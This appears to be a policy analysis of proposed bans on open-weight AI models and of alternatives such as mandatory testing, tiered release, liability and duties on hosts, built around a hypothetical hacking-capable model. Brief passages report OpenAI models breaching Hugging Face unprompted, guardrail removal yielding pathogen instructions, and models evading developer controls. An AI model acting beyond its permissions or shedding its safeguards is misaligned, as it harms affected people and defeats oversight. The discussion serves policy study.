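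If publishing weights became illegal, AI companies could still study their own models, and the law could exempt approved outsiders. But outsiders would need permission from a company or an official to check that company's claims. Researchers who seemed likely to embarrass the company might not get permission.

A ban on only the most capable models would damage research much less, because a lot of this work, including *TamperBench*, uses small models. But researchers could no longer check whether their findings hold for the largest models, where a mistake would matter most.

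### Privacy and protection from withdrawal

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to an AI company. Closed services can offer contracts that limit what they keep, and many customers will find this sufficient, but a contract does not override a court order. Chatham House describes growing concern, even among American allies, about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad.

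Only organisations that run the model themselves get the full benefit. Analysts at theCUBE Research gave open weights eight out of ten for operational control, but warned that a company needs the skill to run and maintain them. A company that pays someone else to do this gives up some of that control. If it rents an open-weight model from an inference provider, it has more choice of supplier than OpenAI's customers, but it still sends its data to another company.

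The value of protection from withdrawal became clearer in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled its two best models after the Commerce Department's letter. This showed that paying customers could lose a model overnight without having done anything wrong. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded an AI music company, told the paper that losing Fable 5 made him see open models as an alternative. The withdrawal began only in mid-June, so it cannot explain much of the closed companies' decline on OpenRouter since January.

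Having a model's weights protects a user only from losing that version. A company that has built its product on Kimi K3 can keep using the model for as long as the licence allows, but it still depends on Moonshot for the next version.

### Countries without a leading laboratory

Governments that cannot afford to train a leading model can adapt an open-weight one to their own language and laws. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, drawn from an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Of the 40 that disclosed how they built their models, 23 used an open-weight base for at least some of their work. The other 17 trained their models from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus.

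In August, CNAS (2026) found that three-fifths of the foreign base models still came from American companies. Projects in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Greece and Chile use Meta's Llama, the most popular base model in the index, and Ukraine chose Google's Gemma, according to the Tony Blair Institute. But Chinese models were gaining. Qwen was the base for one project before 2025 and for a new one every quarter of that year, including K2-Think, the flagship model of the United Arab Emirates.

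If the United States banned publishing weights, these governments would keep their copies of Llama, but they would not get its successors and would have a strong reason to switch to Qwen. Just Security predicts the same for universities, start-ups and public-interest groups, and expects the country whose models they adopt to gain lasting influence over technical standards.

China may not remain a dependable supplier either. In July, the Chinese commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The options included barring public release. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, treats Beijing's draft export controls as a possible shift away from its long support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*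 (2026) warns that a cut-off could devastate start-ups and research institutions around the world.

These countries therefore have the most to lose from a joint ban by the United States and China, the kind most likely to work. Without new American or Chinese models to adapt, they would have to rely on Mistral, train their own models or buy access to a foreign company's models.

Open weights do not make a country fully independent. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. An imported model may also contain political censorship that its new owner has not noticed. But a government that holds the weights can at least look for such problems, and nobody abroad can switch the model off.

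### What the technology companies asked for

On July 24, 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already described sanctions as "on the table". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by August 3, according to Microsoft.

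The signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let organisations choose the right model for each job at the right price, increase competition among suppliers, and let customers keep control of their data and what they build. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open models let more people find flaws and help people defend against cyberattacks.

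They concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their answer is that the government should not prohibit open weights. They ask it to do the following:

- Give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.
- Invest in shared datasets, tools and tests.
- Avoid "premature restrictions on open models".
- Treat distillation as a normal technique, and deal with unlawful extraction through narrower rules.

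The last request surprised Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026). It is also the least related to the letter's main subject, since a developer can distil a model without publishing the result.

The evidence on prices and adoption supports much of the economic argument. The safety argument is incomplete because the letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological weapons, where defenders would respond most slowly. The signatories also do not specify when a restriction would no longer be premature. Someone could agree with nearly everything in the letter and still want the government to block one unusually dangerous model.

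#### What the signatories stand to gain

Many of the letter's signatories would lose money under a ban. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's sales. Customers pay Together AI and Fireworks AI to run open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. DoorDash uses open models, and the House committees wrote to it about its use of Chinese ones a week after the letter appeared.

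Self-interest explains OpenAI's and Google's signatures less easily, because both earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. But they also publish open ones, gpt-oss and Gemma, so signing the letter does them little harm and may earn them some goodwill with developers. Non-profit groups such as the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI also signed. The number of signatures is still poor evidence that the letter's claims are true, since most of the signatories share the same interest, though that doesn't make the claims false.

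### Would closed laboratories gain?

Supporters of open weights often suspect that closed laboratories want restrictions to remove a cheaper competitor. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open models would favour closed ones in the United States and hand leadership in open models to other countries.

The laboratories would very probably gain from a ban. An analyst quoted by Hürriyet Daily News said GLM-5.2 put pressure on their prices, and a ban would ease that pressure. They would not win every displaced customer, because some would switch to a cheap closed model or drop the task. If only Chinese models were banned, American publishers of open weights, such as Meta and Reflection AI, would share the gain.

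It is much less clear that the laboratories are seeking a ban. OpenAI and Google signed a letter opposing one. Anthropic did not sign, but three days later it said it had never advocated one. Its proposals for testing and for action against distillation could still help it commercially. A safety rule can be justified even if it enriches the company that proposed it, but legislators should then look harder at the evidence.

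The larger worry is that a ban could concentrate power. If only a few companies can offer capable AI, they can decide who uses it and on what terms, and a government can control everyone's access by pressuring those companies. Open weights weaken this control because people can keep and modify the models they already have, though open weights do little to spread the ability to train new ones. A ban also would not prevent the concentration of power that Anthropic fears most, in which an authoritarian government secretly trains a powerful model and gives it only to its army.

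### Who would lose under each form of ban

The table assumes an American law that covers models of every level of ability.

| What the law forbids | Who loses most | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | American developers of open models, and foreign governments that build on them | Existing copies, new foreign models and closed models |
| Hosting weights or running models for customers | Hosting platforms, inference providers, and start-ups without their own hardware | Copies on their own machines, and closed models |
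| Possessing weights | Independent researchers, hobbyists, and organisations that process sensitive data in private | Closed models only |
| Business use | Companies with thin margins and high AI costs | Closed models, at higher prices for some tasks |
| Chinese models only | Companies that build on Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek | American and European open models, and closed models |

A ban on possession would cause the greatest loss, since it would end private use and most independent research. It would also be the hardest to enforce, so people who obeyed it would lose these benefits while many others kept their copies.

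A ban on Chinese models would leave legal substitutes, but they would not be as good. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese models. The House committees also examined whether American policy forces companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. If the government helped to build a good American alternative first, a later ban on Chinese models would do much less harm.

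### All open models, or only the most capable?

Most of these benefits do not depend on the most capable models. Airbnb summarises support calls with an adapted Qwen model, and many national projects began with versions of Llama that are now far behind the frontier. In their letter, the technology companies recommend saving frontier models for the hardest problems and using smaller, specialised ones for everything else. These benefits are a good argument against banning all open-weight models, but they give little reason to oppose a ban on only the few most capable.

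If those few were withheld, programmers would still lose products built on them or pay more for them, and some defenders would lose tools they can run themselves. Anysphere said its Moonshot-based programming model performed comparably to leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. The best closed models would also face less price competition.

How much programmers would lose depends on which danger the government tests for. Developers can filter out knowledge of pathogens much more cleanly than hacking skill, so programmers would lose little under a limit based on help with biological weapons. A limit based on hacking ability would keep some of the most useful open models off the market.

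The losses would also grow if the limit never changed. Models that only the leading laboratories can build today may be ordinary business tools in two years, so a limit that at first banned only a few exceptional models would gradually ban most of the useful ones.

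## Which measures short of a ban are available, and what would each achieve?

Governments can restrict dangerous releases without banning open weights in general. They can also impose duties on the companies that host and run models, make developers pay for damage, or punish only the people who misuse a model. To compare these measures, suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a model it has trained, which this section calls the exploit model. The model builds a complete attack in half its attempts on ExploitBench, the set of known browser flaws on which GLM-5.3 succeeds about one time in eight. Users could remove its refusals, and no model already available for download is nearly as good at hacking.

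### Anthropic's alternative to a ban

In Anthropic's statement of July 27, 2026, Dario Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This danger is the same whether or not the weights are public. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). He thinks open weights may increase these risks.

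He proposes three policies:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Crack down on industrial-scale distillation of American models.
- Require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed and whatever their country of origin.

Chip controls and measures against distillation mainly address the fear that China will overtake the United States. Amodei argues that China can't do so without American chips, because it makes too few advanced ones itself, and that distillation lets Chinese companies get better models out of the chips they have. He expects chip controls to also help against misuse, because they make it harder to train models outside American jurisdiction.

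Neither policy would affect the American company with the exploit model, though they might delay a Chinese equivalent. Stout concludes that export controls, including those on chips, achieve a delay at best. He cites a study which found that a 2007 American export rule cut Chinese imports of the targeted goods at first but also pushed the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents. Even a delay of a few months could help against hacking if defenders used the time to repair software.

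Stout also wants to stop distillation, but he would leave most of that work to the AI companies. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stopping this would probably slow Chinese progress in general ability more than in hacking, because Z.AI improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability by training it directly on cyber tasks.

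### Testing the model that an attacker would have

Amodei's third policy, mandatory testing, has wide support. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including independent assessment and evaluation before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations.

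An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It would fine developers that refused to take part at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

Tests of an open-weight model must measure what a capable attacker could make of it. If testers try the exploit model as published, it may refuse, which reveals little about what a criminal could do with a modified copy a week later. Testers should first remove the model's refusals, then train it further on hacking, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and connect it to the tools an attacker would use. If the developer relies on filtered training data, testers should also try to teach the model what was filtered out.

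Mark MacCarthy reports in Tech Policy Press that a researcher at the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. MacCarthy argues that developers should install safeguards even though users can remove them. That is reasonable because refusals stop some casual misuse, but a regulator should not count those refusals when deciding whether a release is safe.

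Testers may also miss some of what a model can do, because they have weeks to study it and attackers have years. Better software for running the model could also make it more dangerous without any change to its weights. A regulator can retest a closed model and restrict it later, but it needs to set a margin of safety before an open model is released.

Testing also takes staff. In June OpenAI proposed a mandatory evaluation by CAISI that could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead once a deadline passed, even if the evaluation was unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that this requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep pace with every release. It adds that the government might test models faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors, since there are roughly five frontier laboratories. Including open-weight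 developers would increase the workload, and a missed deadline would do more damage with their models because nobody could recall the weights.

The White House's voluntary framework avoids these difficulties by exempting open weights, Tech Brew reports. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption but suggests that the government publish the categories of capability that concern it and encourage open-weight developers to release reproducible evaluations. An honest company would then reveal what the exploit model can do, but it could still publish the weights.

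### What happens to a model that fails?

If testers remove the exploit model's safeguards and find that it breaks into browsers as capably as the company feared, the company could still sell access to it, with filters and checks on customers. But the company can't add a lasting safeguard to the weights, so a law that requires the model to pass the test before release would forbid publishing them. MacCarthy accepts this and argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government bans the models that fail. Amodei did not explain in July what should happen when a model fails.

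Anthropic has given Congress a draft bill that sets out when the government could block a model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

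This rule might not cover the exploit model. Testers can show that it breaks into browsers, but to show that a billion-dollar attack is imminent, they would need to know who will use the model and against whom. By the time officials had evidence of a particular attack, the weights would already be public. A narrow rule like this protects developers from arbitrary decisions and suits closed models, which the government can stop later, but "imminent" is the wrong test for open weights.

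The other proposals would make it easier to block the exploit model:

- The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which amounts to a licence.
- A Senate draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
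- The July text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its sponsor has since revised, treated risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The company could have argued that the exploit model helps programmers and defenders, and nobody has good figures for either side of that comparison.

Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. These orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An emergency order against an open-weight model would work well only if the Secretary issued it before the company posted the files.

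For the exploit model, then, mandatory testing ends in a ban on publishing, and supporters of testing should admit this. Mandatory testing still differs from a general ban. Airbnb could keep adapting Qwen models for customer support because they would fall below the limit. The company with the exploit model could publish a weaker version and sell the full one as a service, or apply again once software makers had fixed more flaws. The government would also have to produce a test result that the company could dispute, which would help the law survive a First Amendment challenge. The practical difference would depend on how many models failed.

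### Who sets the limit, and should it move?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses a computing-power threshold to decide which developers must submit models. This criterion is simple, and developers know before training whether the rule will apply. But Amodei points out that distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so a distilled model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Officials could use computing power as one trigger for testing, but they would need the test results to judge whether a release is too dangerous.

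In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advised against restricting open weights, recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights are released. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, want government AI safety institutes to develop the limits and testing methods, because formal standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization work too slowly. They would involve specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, and possibly intelligence and biosecurity agencies with classified information.

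Experts can still disagree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological design tools and found that they could not yet create a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The RAND Corporation looked at general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance in biology. Both agreed that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. But an official who read only the National Academies report might keep watching, while one who read only the RAND report might set a limit now. Technical staff can choose the tests, but legislators should decide how much risk to accept, because that is a political judgement.

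They also have to decide whether the limit should change over time. A limit fixed at today's level of hacking ability would eventually catch even models that could exploit only flaws repaired years earlier. If the limit instead allowed any model no more capable of hacking than those people can already download, one reckless publisher could raise it for everyone. For example, if a Chinese laboratory released a model equal to the exploit model, the American company could then publish its own. Özcan and colleagues similarly complain in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing models rests on a moving target.

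A sensible compromise is a fixed limit that officials review every few months. They could raise the limit for hacking as defences improve, but they would have much less reason to raise it for help with a pandemic weapon, because defences against pandemics improve slowly.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose basing how openly a model is released on the evidence that it is safe. Most models would stay freely available. If a model exceeded a safety limit but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it. Özcan and colleagues compare this to dbGaP and UK Biobank, two collections of genetic and health data that only approved users can access. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without obtaining the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these levels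 of access.

Browser makers and security researchers could use the exploit model in a sandbox to find flaws before criminals do. Giving them the weights would be much riskier, because a single leak would make the weights available to anyone, as happened with Meta's first Llama model. The sandbox is safer because the model is no longer open-weight, but its users would depend on the operator for access.

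### Release after a delay

A developer can also give defenders private access to a model before publishing its weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, but for only two weeks. If software makers fixed half of the remaining flaws each month (a hypothetical rate), about 71% would remain after two weeks, 13% after three months and 2% after six. At that rate, a delay of several months would be far better than two weeks at protecting users of the software that the exploit model would likely be used to attack.

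Delaying the release of a model that can find software exploits would not protect a hospital that fails to install the patches, and the model could still find flaws in new software. Other laboratories might also publish an equally capable model during the delay. Open-weight models trail the most capable models so closely that an American delay of more than a few months would probably achieve little unless Chinese developers observed it too. A few months would be far too short to prepare vaccines against biological weapons.

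*Position* (2025) proposes using a delay to increase openness. Any company that releases a frontier model would later have to publish a much smaller "analog", distilled from the original and trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers would get weights to study while the full exploit-capable model stayed private. The analog would presumably be less capable of hacking, but testers would need to confirm that before its release.

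### A safe harbour in return for openness

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving American AI companies a safe harbour from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations. The companies want to cooperate, but they worry that agreements between competitors could break antitrust law. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems.

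Özcan and colleagues would restrict open release as its dangers grow, while the Manhattan Institute wants to relieve a shortage of good American open-weight models. Both proposals rely on testing. Under either one, the exploit model would fail its evaluation and the company would keep it private, but under the Manhattan Institute's plan the company would still have to release another model to the public.

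The plan depends on companies wanting antitrust protection enough to accept the deal. A company that declined could publish nothing, or publish the exploit model without any evaluation. The plan also would not affect Moonshot and Z.AI, though better American models might win over some of their users.

### Required filtering, or payment for it

A law could require developers to remove certain hazardous material from their training data. Regulators would inspect the filter and then test whether an attacker could easily restore the missing knowledge. This requirement is promising for pathogen research, where filtering works best and places little burden on the developer. It would hardly reduce a model's ability to write exploits, which comes from general programming ability.

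Hedlin wants the federal government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety, with payment only on delivery. This would reward careful filtering and help fund research into removing hacking ability, which nobody yet knows how to do cleanly. He also hopes other countries, including China, will adopt the methods. But the payments would not stop anyone willing to forgo them from publishing the exploit model.

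### Duties on hosting platforms and inference providers

Congress could require Hugging Face to check that a highly capable model has passed its tests before listing it, and to remove failed models and stripped copies when someone reports them. MacCarthy would enforce his ban on failed models through such platforms and cloud companies. The *Washington Examiner* piece suggests a milder step: developers would publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each model. Users could then confirm that they have the original, but a platform could not use the hash to recognise a stripped copy.

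The law could require inference providers to identify their customers, keep logs and close accounts used for attacks. If the exploit model were legal, these duties would reduce misuse on rented computers while placing a modest burden on honest customers. Checking identities would probably work better than filtering requests, because attackers and defenders often send similar requests, but a hospital's security team can prove who it is. A gang with its own processors, or with a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate, would avoid both identity checks and filters.

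### Liability for foreseeable misuse

Making developers pay for the harm their models do would give them a reason to consider that harm before publishing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That fits the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out without anyone telling them to. It fits the exploit model poorly, because if a criminal orders that model to attack a hospital, the attack is intended. Covering that attack would require a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse by others, like the one in SB 1047.

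Even a well-written duty would deter less than it should, because victims would struggle to prove which model the attacker used. Suppose publishing the exploit model would cause $200 million in damage, and victims could trace only a tenth of it to the model. The company would expect to pay $20 million, so it would publish if the release was worth $30 million to it. The duty would also deter too little when the potential damage is very large, since a company cannot pay more than it owns.

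Liability can deter harmless releases too, because a university may not be able to afford even a lawsuit it would win. A safe harbour would help by protecting developers who tested the stripped model properly and found it below the limit. Unlike the safe harbour proposed by the Manhattan Institute, this one would cover harm done with the model. But it could leave victims without compensation if the required tests were out of date. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting victims challenge a developer's claim to have been careful. The exploit model would not qualify, because it failed its test.

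### Penalties for harmful use alone

Under purely use-based regulation, the company could publish the exploit model, and the law would punish only those who misused it. The United States already forbids breaking into computers, so this is close to current law.

Stout makes the best case for not restricting publishers. He thinks open models may be the only affordable way to give billions of devices tools for detecting phishing and reviewing security logs, since few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a leading closed model. He says this is one reason the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published the automated security systems built for its AI Cyber Challenge. Use-based rules preserve these benefits and don't burden lawful users.

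But many hackers work from abroad under false names, and a longer sentence deters only people who expect to be caught. Use-based rules work better against a business that has to advertise, such as a seller of nudification tools. They are inadequate against a biological weapon because the punishment would come after the deaths. Besides penalties, Stout wants AI companies to secure their laboratories and services, which would make distillation and escapes less likely but would not affect someone running the exploit model at home.

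### The measures compared

| Measure | Who must act | Effect on the exploit model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with power to block | Developers and a regulator | Stays private or behind a controlled service | Does not bind foreign developers without an agreement |
| Testing without power to block | Developers and testers | Public learns of the danger; release can go ahead | Relies on the company's restraint |
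| Release in tiers | Developers and safety institutes | Vetted defenders use it in a sandbox | One leak defeats restricted downloads |
| Delayed release | Developers and software makers | Finds fewer unrepaired flaws when published | Slow repairs; equal models from elsewhere |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Companies that accept the deal | Stays private; company publishes a safer model | Companies can decline |
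| Required filtering | Developers | Almost none | Hacking is too close to programming |
| Host and provider duties | Hosting platforms and inference providers | Harder to find, and riskier to misuse on rented machines | Private machines and foreign providers |
| Liability | Developers, through the courts | Company may decide not to publish | Victims can rarely prove which model caused the harm |
| Penalties for use alone | Police and prosecutors | Release goes ahead; some attackers go to prison | Attackers are hard to identify and often abroad |
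| Chip controls and action on distillation | Governments, chip sellers and AI companies | None on the American model; may delay a Chinese equal | Smuggling, and China's own chips |
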